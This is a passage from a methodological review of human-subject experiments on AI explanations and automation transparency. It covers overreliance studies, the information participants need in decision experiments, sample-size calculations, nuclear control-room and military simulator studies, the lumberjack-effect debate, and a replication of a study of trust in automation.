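People accept right predictions most often with BagNet, but the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong predictions is largest with ProtoPNet. When people choose among four answers, they are most accurate with GradCAM if the model is right, but less accurate with GradCAM (26.4%) than with BagNet (32.0%) if it is wrong. On these figures, GradCAM gives higher average accuracy than BagNet unless the model is right on fewer than about 18% of the photographs. But BagNet's lead when the model is wrong is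 uncertain, because a difference that small could be chance with 50 people per group.

The first task also shows confirmation bias. People who looked at one prediction and its explanation tended to be convinced, and they accepted more than half of the wrong predictions for every method. For GradCAM, their average confidence rating was 2.9 for right predictions and 2.8 for wrong ones. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues used the choice among four answers as their main test because it makes people compare explanations instead of looking for reasons to believe one.

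They attribute the bias to the explanations, but had no group that saw placebo explanations. People may have accepted most of the model's predictions because they assumed it was usually right.

### What participants need to know

Researchers often conclude not only that one group did better than another, but that people relied on a model too much or used an explanation badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that such claims make sense only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision, at least in principle. Participants need to know:

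1. The payoffs, meaning what each choice earns or costs for each outcome.
2. The prior, meaning how common each outcome is.
3. How the signals they see relate to the outcomes, such as how often a flight is late when the model predicts a delay.

Participants need the prior unless the screen directly shows the probability of each outcome in the case at hand.

Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. They see details of each flight, a model's prediction and its confidence. They are told that the model is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. The imagined researchers find that participants who also see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

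The missing prior matters because the right decision depends on how common delays are. Suppose people have only the prediction to go on, and the model is right for 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a predicted delay comes true 80% of the time, so people should not book. If only one in ten is late, the model correctly predicts 80 delays per 1,000 flights and wrongly predicts 180. A predicted delay then comes true only 31% of the time, so people should book anyway. Two participants who guess differently about how common delays are could make opposite decisions for good reasons, and the researchers would count one of them as mistaken.

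Telling people the model's confidence may not solve the problem, because "the model's confidence in its prediction" could refer to this particular prediction or to predictions for flights like this one in general. Hullman and colleagues would either define confidence as the chance that this prediction is right, given the flight's details, or show participants a sample of past flights with their predictions and outcomes before the experiment.

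They also distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. If the forecast makes carrying an umbrella the better bet, someone who carries one on a day that stays dry has not made a mistake. Researchers should therefore compare people's performance with the ideal agent's score, which is the best anyone could do with the same information, rather than with 100%.

When participants have the information they need but still decide badly, researchers can try to find out why. Someone booking flights might misjudge how common delays are (prior loss), misread the screen (receiver loss) or give new information the wrong weight (updating loss). They might also judge the chances correctly but pick the wrong action (optimization loss). Researchers need to ask extra questions to tell these errors apart, such as how likely participants think a delay is. Even then, a bad decision may come from misunderstanding the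 task.

Few experiments have met this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, and their framework could assess the tasks in 39 of them. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Another four described their methods too vaguely to tell whether they had done so.

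Hullman and colleagues argue that leaving out the prior doesn't make an experiment more realistic, even if people outside the laboratory rarely know it, because participants don't have their real goals and beliefs in an experiment. A participant paid 50 cents has less reason to study a flight's details than someone who will miss a wedding if it is late. If researchers leave information out, each participant guesses it, and nobody knows whether these guesses resemble the beliefs people act on in real life.

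The criteria are harder to apply to experts, who are useful partly because they know things the experimenter never told them. Hullman and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see the model's, then treating that judgement as one of the signals. The criteria limit only claims about mistakes. Researchers who randomly assign people to groups can still conclude that the explanation caused one group to do better.

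### Incentives, training and order

Participants also need a reason to try. In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues at first paid a bonus for each test puzzle that people solved without mistakes. In a pilot, people stopped being careful after one mistake because they had already lost the bonus for that puzzle, so the researchers changed the rule to make each mistake cost 20% of the puzzle's bonus. Of the 39 studies that Hullman and colleagues assessed, 14 paid everyone a flat rate, which gave participants no financial reason to do well. In 25, the researchers scored answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay people.

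If people do badly, the explanation may be poor, or they may never have learned how to read it. In HIVE, the ProtoTree model had 511 decision points and took up to ten steps to reach an answer, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. The researchers taught participants how decision trees work and asked them to make only the last two decisions. Participants got 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree right, but their accuracy in judging ProtoTree's predictions was not significantly better than guessing. They evidently understood decision trees in general, so a lack of that understanding does not explain the result. But because they made only the last two decisions, the experiment did not test the full explanation that a user of ProtoTree would see.

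The order of the cases matters because people learn and get tired. Everyone in the chess experiment received the same puzzles in the same order, which is fair for comparing groups but makes changes over time hard to interpret. Average scores in the placebo group fell from 0.130 in practice to 0.102 in the test. Harder puzzles or tiredness could have contributed to that drop, as well as losing the program's help. Dinu and colleagues shuffled the ten pairs for each worker, so that no pair always came first or last.

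Lage and colleagues had one person take the same quiz ten times to see how much practice alone speeds people up. By the end, that person's average response was about two seconds faster, a small change compared with the differences between models in the main experiment. However, one person is not much evidence about how others learn. Learning is a bigger concern when participants find out the right answer after each case, because they know more about the model by the last case than they did at the first. An average over all the cases then combines answers given with different amounts of knowledge about the model.

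### How many people

Suppose people get 70% of decisions right with the prediction alone, and researchers want to detect a rise to 75% with an explanation. They usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of independent decisions they need in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

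Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk in a two-sided test, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For accuracies of 0.70 and 0.75, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 decisions.

Researchers can't get these by asking 63 people to make 20 decisions each, because decisions by the same person are not independent. Some people are better at the task than others, so a person's twentieth answer adds less information than the first answer from someone new. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. It is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from lasting differences between people. If each person makes m decisions, researchers must multiply the total by the design effect:

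design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 decisions per person and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the researchers need about 3,620 decisions in each group, or 181 people. If ρ were 0.2, they would need about 300 people per group. To detect a rise to only 72%, with ρ at 0.1, they would need about 1,170.

Asking each person to make more decisions helps less and less, as the table shows for ρ at 0.1.

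| Decisions per person | People per group, 70% to 75% | People per group, 70% to 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 8,080 |
| 5 | 350 | 2,260 |
| 20 | 181 | 1,170 |
| 40 | 153 | 990 |
| 100 | 136 | 880 |

Including a placebo requires even more participants, because it adds a third group and because a real explanation is likely to differ less from a placebo than from no explanation. The difference between the real explanation and the placebo was about three percentage points in Lai and Tan's experiment, and detecting a rise from 70% to 73% takes about 515 people per group.

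Samples of this size are affordable with online workers. HIVE paid $12 an hour and spent $70 on one study with 50 people. At $12 an hour, if 20 decisions take 15 minutes, two groups of 181 people would cost about $1,090 before fees, and two groups of 1,170 would cost about $7,020. Radiologists are hard to recruit even for small studies, so samples this large are not feasible with them.

Lage and colleagues found that even online workers could be too expensive. They wanted a program to time people on one model after another, searching for the one that people found easiest to use. In a pilot, they collected 33 responses for one decision tree and 24 for another. The mean times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of 3.0 and 2.3 seconds, so the pilot could not show which tree was easier. The first tree had the lower median time, at 26.9 seconds against 30.3, and very slow responses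 affect the median less than the mean.

These standard errors imply that individual people's average times varied by roughly 15 seconds. With that much variation, detecting a five-second difference between two trees would take about 130 people per tree, and a two-second difference about 830. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full search would cost around $1,000 even with groups as small as those in the pilot. They decided variation among workers made this approach too costly.

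Instead, they recruited a few machine-learning researchers and timed the same people on every model. This is called a within-subjects design, unlike a between-subjects design, where each group sees something different. Since slow people are slow on every model, differences between people largely cancel out. Response times varied much less, but with only seven to nine people for most models, the differences between models were still not statistically significant.

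Testing each person both with and without the explanation can also greatly reduce the number of people needed to detect a difference in accuracy. If each person made 10 decisions each way and everyone benefited equally, a study of about 113 people could detect a rise from 70% to 75%, compared with 362 people split between two groups. But people can't unlearn an explanation. In the apartment experiments, people who had seen how the model worked seemed to use what they had learned when they later estimated prices on their own. If that happens, the decisions made without an explanation are no longer a clean comparison. Researchers can vary which condition comes first, but that does not remove the problem if learning carries over mostly in one direction.

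### When everyone judges the same cases

The calculation allows for differences between people but not between cases. In most experiments, everyone judges the same small set of cases. If one radiograph is unusually hard, everybody tends to get it wrong, so different people's answers are not independent.

When all the groups judge the same cases, the difficulty of each case affects them equally and mostly cancels out. But an explanation may help on some cases and hurt on others, and this variation does not cancel out. Suppose it raises accuracy by 15 points on half of all possible cases and lowers it by 5 on the other half, for an average gain of 5. In a random sample of 20 cases, the average gain will typically fall between about 0.6 and 9.4 points, and only adding cases can narrow that range, however many people take part.

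Researchers can account for both people and cases with a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that estimates the effect of the explanation and the variation between people and cases together. A simple version for right and wrong answers is:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × explanation + personᵢ + caseⱼ

The explanation term is 1 if the person saw an explanation and 0 if not, so β₁ is the effect of the explanation. Each person has a random intercept that adjusts for ability, and each case has one that adjusts for easiness. The model treats the people and cases as samples from larger populations, so 20 answers about one hard radiograph don't count as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

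Lukassen and colleagues used a random intercept for each case because the same 60 cases appeared under every condition. A random intercept allows some cases to be easier than others but keeps the explanation's effect, β₁, the same for all of them. Adding a random slope lets β₁ vary from case to case. Lukassen and colleagues also checked their results with random slopes, and their main conclusions did not change.

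In the Airbnb experiment, Dinu and colleagues estimated how able each person was and how easy each of the ten listings was, and found that the listings varied more than the people. Even at the low end of their estimate, a listing one standard deviation easier than average would raise a person's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 64%. They warn that the listings did not follow a bell curve, so this figure is rough. Each group gave about 1,000 answers, but all were about the same ten listings, so no one can tell from them, with any statistical model, how the charts would affect people's judgements of very different listings.

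## Transparent automation in control rooms and military simulations

Most of the explanations described so far accompanied a single prediction, which a person could accept or reject. In a control room, automation acts continuously, and operators have to follow what it is doing so that they can step in when something goes wrong. Human factors researchers have tested whether operators do this better when they can see more of how the automation works, an idea they call automation transparency. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) defines it as the principle that operators should be able to observe directly what automation is responsible for, what it can do, and its goals, activities or effects. Transparency is then a property of the display, and operators may still not understand what they see, so researchers have to test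 transparent displays on people.

In other fields, "transparent" has the opposite meaning. Engineers who design remotely operated robots call a system transparent when operators can forget it is there and feel that they are handling objects directly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls this "seeing-through" transparency and the human factors kind "seeing-into" transparency.

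They use the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can happen when designers choose the wrong one. Boeing mounted larger engines further forward and higher than on earlier 737s, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. To make the aircraft handle like the older ones, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. Pilots had no way to see when MCAS was active, and the flight manual did not mention it. In two fatal accidents, faulty sensors triggered MCAS when it was not needed, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not understand.

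Skraaning and colleagues accept that not all automation needs to be visible to its operators. For example, electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little reason to show drivers how it works. Below, transparency means being able to see how the automation works.

### Why transparency should help

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators cannot check a computer that decides faster than they do. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes another difficulty, the "automation conundrum". The more reliable automation becomes, the less likely the person supervising it is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

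If the screen shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next, operators do not have to work this out from temperatures and pressures. They should notice problems sooner and be better able to judge when to take over. Researchers therefore expected transparency to improve situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They worried mainly about workload, because operators would have more to read.

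### Three experiments in nuclear simulators

Skraaning and Jamieson tested the principle with licensed operating crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole nuclear plant. Two of their three experiments concerned the automation of individual devices. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure, and interlocks block unsafe actions. Limitations and protections keep readings within set bounds, and programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. Any of these can change the plant's state without an operator doing anything.

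In the transparent versions, the screens showed automatic activity next to the component it affected. Crews also had displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and received written and spoken messages about what the automation was doing. One of the two experiments compared messages that identified only the failed equipment with messages that also gave the reason for the failure.

In the remaining experiment, automation carried out plant-wide procedures, taking the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power while the crew dealt with system failures (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*). Crews without transparency had to use the plant's readings to infer what the automation was doing. The transparent version added two displays showing the step in progress, any alerts, the list of actions to take, and a record of past and current activity.

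The table gives the effects of transparency as van de Merwe and colleagues report them.

| Measure | Individual devices (two experiments) | Whole start-up (one experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better in one, when messages said why equipment had failed; no difference in the other | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Response to system failures | Faster | No clear benefit |
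| Detecting abnormal readings | Better | Worse |
| Achieving the goals of the task | Better | No difference |

The gain in awareness is the least certain of these benefits. Both device experiments measured it with a questionnaire called SART, on which operators rate their own awareness. In another experiment in the review, transparency improved awareness when researchers tested what people knew about the situation, but not when people rated themselves on SART. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that SART measures confidence more than awareness, so the nuclear crews who learned why equipment had failed may only have felt more confident. The faster responses and better detection are stronger evidence that transparency helped, because they do not depend on the crews' self-ratings.

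The start-up experiment is harder to explain. Skraaning and Jamieson cautiously conclude that transparency works for individual devices, but that designers should not assume it also works for automated agents that run procedures on their own. Skraaning and colleagues add that the extra information may have overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. This fits the finding that crews with the extra displays detected fewer abnormal readings and checked the system less often. These crews did not report a higher workload, but they could have been distracted without feeling busier.

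The location of the information may also have mattered. In the device experiments, much of it was next to the component, where operators were already looking. In the start-up experiment, it was on separate screens, so operators had to look away from the plant to read it. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the benefits of transparency depend on how well designers build it into the existing displays.

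The content may have been of little use to the crews, even if they read it. As Guo and colleagues argue, information is useful only if it changes what an ideal decision-maker does. An operator who has to find a failed pump may not gain much from knowing which step of the start-up the automation has reached.

The experiments cannot show which of these explanations is right, because the type of automation, the position of the displays and the crews' job all changed together. The crews were also unfamiliar with automation that controlled a whole plant, and the start-up experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by showing the same start-up information on the main screens for some crews and on separate screens for others.

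### Military robots and planning programs

Military researchers have tried to specify what a transparent system should show. Their most influential scheme is the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed for people working with robots and other automated agents. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) describes its three levels:

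1. The automation's goals, intentions and proposed actions.
2. The reasoning behind them.
3. The outcomes it projects, and how uncertain they are.

Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used this model. In two similar experiments, participants defended a base with unmanned land, air and sea vehicles. A program proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and participants had to pick the best one. In both experiments, people with more transparent displays gave more correct responses. In one, they accepted more of the program's correct proposals and rejected more of its incorrect ones.

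So in the first of these experiments, people had not simply become more willing to follow the program. But they may still not have understood it, because a display that gives the reasons for a plan can also teach people useful facts about the vehicles or the terrain.

The results were weaker when people only had to watch. In several experiments, participants monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers, and looked out for threats nearby. In one, transparency helped people understand the situation and predict what would come next, but no such effect appeared in others. There was also little evidence that it helped people spot threats, which is not surprising, since knowing what the robot intends to do gives people little information about other dangers.

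Some of the added information may have been too obvious to help. In one experiment, a robot reported what it saw and did, such as that it was turning left because there was an obstacle on its right. Some participants also learned that the robot was turning to avoid a collision, but they were no more aware of the situation than the rest.

Skraaning and colleagues reviewed attempts to validate the SAT model and were not convinced by the evidence for any of the four benefits it predicts. Performance sometimes improved as expected, but did not rise consistently from one level of transparency to the next. Most effects on workload were weak or not statistically significant. Trust rose clearly in one experiment, but only in particular blocks of trials in another. Few experiments reported on situation awareness, and those that did found small effects or none. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted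 researchers to include a baseline group, because comparing the model's levels with each other does not show how much any of them adds to an ordinary display.

Van de Merwe and colleagues also found that researchers had assigned the same kind of information to different levels in different displays, and sometimes to more than one level in the same display. Even the laboratory that developed the model was inconsistent. They describe its display for the robot squad member, in which Level 1 was the robot's current resources, such as its battery, and uncertainty was an addition to the three levels. In its display for planning vehicle missions, Level 1 was basic information about the plan, and uncertainty was part of Level 3. Two experiments that both compared Level 1 with Level 3 could therefore have tested quite different things. If their results disagree, nobody can tell whether the model is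 wrong or whether one of the displays did not follow it.

The levels are also cumulative, so people at Level 3 see everything from Levels 1 and 2. An improvement at Level 3 might come from the projections alone or from combining them with the reasons, and a decline might come from having too much to read. Researchers could test this with a display that shows projections but no reasons.

### Reviews and later experiments

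Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that transparency showed promise when people respond to automation's proposals, or supervise automation and can intervene. In those settings, transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload. They cautioned that some samples were small, with as few as 10 people. Only four of the 17 experiments used people with relevant expertise, and in two of those the experts were car drivers.

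A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) was more positive. As Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) report in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, it found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also increased situation awareness and dependence on the automation. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from people deferring to the automation more often, rather than getting better at telling good advice from bad.

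According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, transparency usually makes people more accurate in accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But some experiments found no benefit, and in one, people became less accurate because they were biased towards agreeing with the automation.

Another experiment, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), found that transparency did not make decisions more accurate or change workload. With it, people checked the automation less and did not spend extra time on high-risk decisions. The researchers counted this as a benefit because people reached equally good decisions with less effort. However, people who check less are less likely to catch a rare mistake, and an experiment that includes few such mistakes would not reveal this harm.

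Pharmer and colleagues found that the kind of transparency matters. Participants steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with advice from an imperfect program. They followed the advice more often and did better when the instructions explained which features of the situation the program used. In a second experiment, displaying the program's confidence in each recommendation brought no benefit. Researchers would count both as transparency, but people received the general explanation only once, whereas they had a new confidence rating to interpret for every decision.

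### The lumberjack effect

One argument for transparency is that it can help people who lose track of a task when automation takes over more of it. Human factors researchers disagree about whether this happens to professionals.

The dispute is about the degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes over more of a task, or later stages of it, from the person. A program that highlights an abnormal pressure has a low degree of automation. One that recommends closing a valve has a higher degree, and one that closes the valve itself has the highest of the three.

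In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize its results in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). When automation worked, a higher degree of it improved performance and reduced workload. When it failed, people who had relied on a higher degree of automation performed worse, and they had been less aware of the situation beforehand. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. According to slides from NASA, performance drops most the first time the automation fails.

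Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested these predictions with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews used a computerized procedure system to run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three increasing degrees of automation. In some cases, a valve failed to close.

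Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse, and their workload was no different. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

The rise in awareness is less certain than this conclusion suggests. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning report F(3, 63) = 2.68, p = .05 for the test of any difference between the four conditions, which is right at the usual threshold. They describe the effect as large because partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.30, but that figure comes from a test for a steady rise across the conditions. The overall test implies (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63), or about 0.11.

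### The objections to the nuclear experiment

Wickens and colleagues made five objections, the most basic being that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people lose the automation they depend on, or when it makes a mistake. In the experiment, a valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A system that helps people handle faults could well help them more when it is more automated, as long as the system itself does not fail.

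*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) draws on Skraaning's work with Jamieson, which defines automation failure more broadly. Automation can work as designed and still cause an accident, as MCAS did when faulty sensors triggered it. It can also hide a broken component, or keep running without detecting the fault. On this definition, a faulty valve can be part of an automation failure, and operators may meet such failures more often than a complete loss of the automation. This is a good reason to study them, but it does not answer the objection, because the experiment still did not create the situation in which the lumberjack effect predicts harm.

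The second objection is that the awareness questionnaire asked operators which of the plant's readings were important, not what those readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open or closed, so general knowledge of the plant might be enough to answer the questions. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in its defense that scores changed with the scenario and that it had worked well in another experiment. This shows that the questionnaire measures something, but operators could recognize that different readings matter in different scenarios without knowing their current values.

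Wickens and colleagues also objected that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted the operators' reports. With more automation, operators reported more difficulty cooperating with it and staying involved in the task. Both differences were statistically clear (partial eta squared was 0.41 for cooperation and 0.20 for staying involved). Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to performance, which had not changed. People's opinions of a system are often a poor guide to how well they perform with it, as the experiments on explanations showed. But these operators were reporting the problem that the lumberjack effect describes, and they may have kept up their performance only by working around it.

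The fourth objection was that eight crews may be too few. If the most automated version slowed crews' response to a failure by 15 seconds on average, and the delay varied between crews with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, an experiment with eight crews would detect the delay less than a quarter of the time. Even if the average delay were 30 seconds, the experiment would miss it about a third of the time. Jamieson and Skraaning defended the number of crews on the grounds that similar experiments in the same laboratory had found the expected effects. Those experiments show that the laboratory can detect some effects, but not that it would detect a delay of this size.

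The significant results may also be less certain than they look. Eight crews each worked under all four conditions, which would normally give a test with (8 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 21 error degrees of freedom, but the tests of awareness and of the operators' reports have 63. The analysis therefore probably counted members of the same crew, or several scenarios from each crew, as separate observations. Such observations are not independent, so this weakens both the evidence that awareness rose, which Jamieson and Skraaning emphasize, and the evidence from the operators' reports, which Wickens and colleagues emphasize.

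Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between a benefit when automation works and a harm when it fails, so testing it fully requires measuring both. Jamieson and Skraaning had measured routine performance in an earlier experiment in another nuclear simulator. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or how people dealt with failures. However, most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, so the earlier experiment is weak evidence about crews who depend on such a system.

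Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They saw no reason to dismiss results that show no effect, and suspected that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory is trivially small. They may be right, but a result compatible with both no delay and a long delay cannot establish that the effect is small.

### From students to licensed operators

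Jamieson and Skraaning's wider argument does not depend on this one experiment. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included anyone other than students. In those four, the lumberjack pattern largely disappears. The degree of automation had no measurable effect on air traffic controllers' performance, workload or awareness. Airline pilots performed better in routine conditions with more automation. In one experiment, military personnel working outside their own speciality performed worse in routine conditions with more automation, which contradicts even the lumberjack effect's prediction that automation improves routine performance.

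Wickens and colleagues agreed that the meta-analysis lacked experiments with real operators in complex settings. But they complained that Jamieson and Skraaning had pointed out the weaknesses of experiments that supported the lumberjack effect and not of those that contradicted it.

The meta-analysis's scoring method also makes the results for experts hard to interpret. For each experiment, it ranked the degrees of automation and the results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 to 1. Results received different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant, so an experiment too small to find any significant difference scored 0 whether or not automation had an effect. Experiments with professionals tend to be small, so one would expect many of them to score 0 even if automation had an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves say they have doubts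 about this method.

There are good reasons why professionals might respond differently from students. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from one cannot predict what happens in the other. A student with a few hours of training on a laboratory task may know little about it beyond what the automation shows. A licensed operator has years of knowledge of the plant, other instruments to consult, and colleagues who may notice what one person misses. A crew of licensed operators could therefore lose track of the automation as much as students do and still recover.

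The same researchers looked for signs of this in the start-up experiment, where automation controlled the whole plant. They searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when crews lost track of what was happening, and identified 17 probable cases. After process experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the loss of performance they had expected did not occur. But every crew worked with highly automated control, so the search could not show whether crews would have done better with less automation.

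Results from novices sometimes carry over to experts. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes experiments at a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission test facility, where students and expert operators used versions of a control room interface. The researchers used an "equal but different" method, which placed comparable mental demands on both groups, and concluded that students can stand in for experts in studies meant to find workload problems. This does not settle the dispute about automation, because two groups can find a task equally demanding and still differ in how well they cope when they lose automated assistance.

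A proper test would need an aid that fails, measures of performance before and after the failure, and a question about what the plant is doing at that moment. It would also need many more than eight crews, and few organizations can spare that many licensed operators. Skraaning describes a newer series of experiments, planned to run until 2026, that tests operators one at a time on a simulator of a small reactor and studies how they deal with failures that automation causes or conceals. Testing individuals makes it easier to get a large enough sample. It also removes the colleagues who might have caught the problem, so any harm measured this way could be greater than the harm to a full crew.

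## Repeating a study with people

Both sides in the dispute over nuclear crews relied on experiments that differed in their tasks, participants and automation, so two results could disagree for many reasons. Researchers can reduce the number of possible reasons by repeating one experiment and changing as little as they can. They can check a result by reanalysis, direct replication or conceptual replication, and a failure means something different in each case.

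In a reanalysis, researchers analyze the original data again. If they follow the original method and get a different answer, somebody has made a mistake. If they use another reasonable method and get a different answer, the original conclusion depended on the choice of method. A reanalysis can't show whether new people would behave the same way.

In a direct replication, researchers repeat the procedure with the same materials and new participants of the same kind. If the replication fails, the original result may have been due to chance, or may have depended on something nobody wrote down. The failure itself may also be due to chance, since a replication with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five.

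In a conceptual replication, researchers test the same claim with a different task, system or population. If it succeeds, the claim is more general than the original experiment could show. If it fails, the claim may be narrower than people thought, but the original result may still be correct for the original setting.

In the apartment experiments, for example, the harm from clear models reappeared with new participants but disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues changed the procedure. The first result seems to have depended on the procedure, but someone who had run only the changed version might have concluded that it was false.

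### Trust in a milk pasteurizer

One of the most cited findings about trust in automation comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996), in which six engineering students ran a simulated plant for pasteurizing milk. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) repeats the experiment and describes the task. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 °C counts towards the operator's score, hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. Operators set the heater by hand and can either set the pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

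The researchers introduced faults in the pump and its display. Depending on the version of the plant, the pump responded exactly as requested, always pumped too much, or varied at random, and its display was accurate or wrong in similar ways. Combining the three kinds of response with the three kinds of display gave nine versions, and every operator ran all of them. After each run, operators rated their trust in the pump, its predictability (whether they could tell what it would do from moment to moment), its dependability (whether they could count on it to do its job) and their faith in it (whether they believed it would cope with new situations).

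Muir had taken these three ideas from a theory of trust between partners, in which people first learn to predict each other, then to depend on each other, and finally to have faith. She expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. Instead, ratings of faith best predicted overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. Later theories of trust in automation built on this work, but Lee knew of no direct challenge to it in the decades that followed.

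Lee had to reprogram the plant and translate the questionnaire into Japanese. Twelve male students, seven of them studying engineering, took part in the first experiment. Three let the vat run empty and crashed the plant, so Lee analysed the other nine. To match the original more closely, all twelve participants in a second experiment studied engineering, and Lee analysed ten of them. The table is based on Lee's own comparison of the three experiments.

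| | Muir and Moray | Lee, first experiment | Lee, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 6 men | 12 men | 6 women and 6 men |
| Bonus for performance | Yes | No | No |
| Pump's starting rate | Unknown | 20 litres per second | 20 litres per second |
| Training | 7 sessions and a score of 80% | 7 sessions and a score of 80% | 7 sessions or a score of 80% |
| Runs of each version | 4 | 4 | 1 |
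| Average score | 97.3% | 93.6% | 87.5% |
| Time with automatic pump | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Best predictor of trust | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |

In both of Lee's experiments, dependability best predicted trust at first. After people first used the automatic pump, Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models account for the data, favoured dependability over faith by about 97 to 1 in the first experiment and 13 to 1 in the second. The evidence that faith became the best predictor late in the second experiment is much weaker, since it was favoured over predictability by only about 1.1 to 1. Lee took part of this analysis from a paper by Long and colleagues that reports the same early role for dependability, so the two probably describe some of the same students and do not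 count as separate confirmations.

### Whether the original finding was wrong

Muir and Moray's result could easily have been due to chance. Lee's analysis used one set of ratings per person at each stage. If Muir and Moray did the same, they ranked three predictors using six data points. An observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.98 with six people, and from 0.29 to 0.96 with nine.

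The three ratings also overlap. After the first training session in Lee's first experiment, dependability accounted for 92% of the variation in trust and predictability for 83%. When predictors are this similar, a few different answers can change which one predicts trust best. The wording may add to the problem, because asking whether people can count on the pump is close to asking whether they trust it. If the Japanese translation made those two questions more similar, dependability would have predicted trust better even if people felt as the original participants had.

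Lee favors the explanation that people have changed. Automation was less familiar in the 1980s, when Muir and Moray ran their experiment, so operators may have had to rely mostly on faith. Lee cites as evidence that the Japanese students used the automatic pump far more than the original participants. But the two groups of Japanese students also differed widely (64% against 27%), although Lee tested them only a few years apart. Most people used the automatic pump either nearly all the time or hardly at all, so the averages depend heavily on a few individuals.

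Lee's statistical tests make the change since the 1980s look more certain than it is. The degrees of freedom imply that the tests compared the averages for the nine versions of the plant, as if each average were one person's result. Because the same operators ran every version, this leaves out most of the variation between individuals.

The rebuilt plant may also have behaved differently. Muir and Moray's article used 20 litres per second as a sample pump rate, but its picture of the plant showed 80. The size of each fault was a percentage of the rate, so the constant error was 2 litres per second in Lee's version and would have been 8 at the higher rate. Smaller errors are harder to notice. Nine of the twelve students in the first experiment realized something was wrong, but they could not say how the faults in the pump differed from those in its display. People who cannot see what a machine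 is doing wrong may form their trust in it differently.

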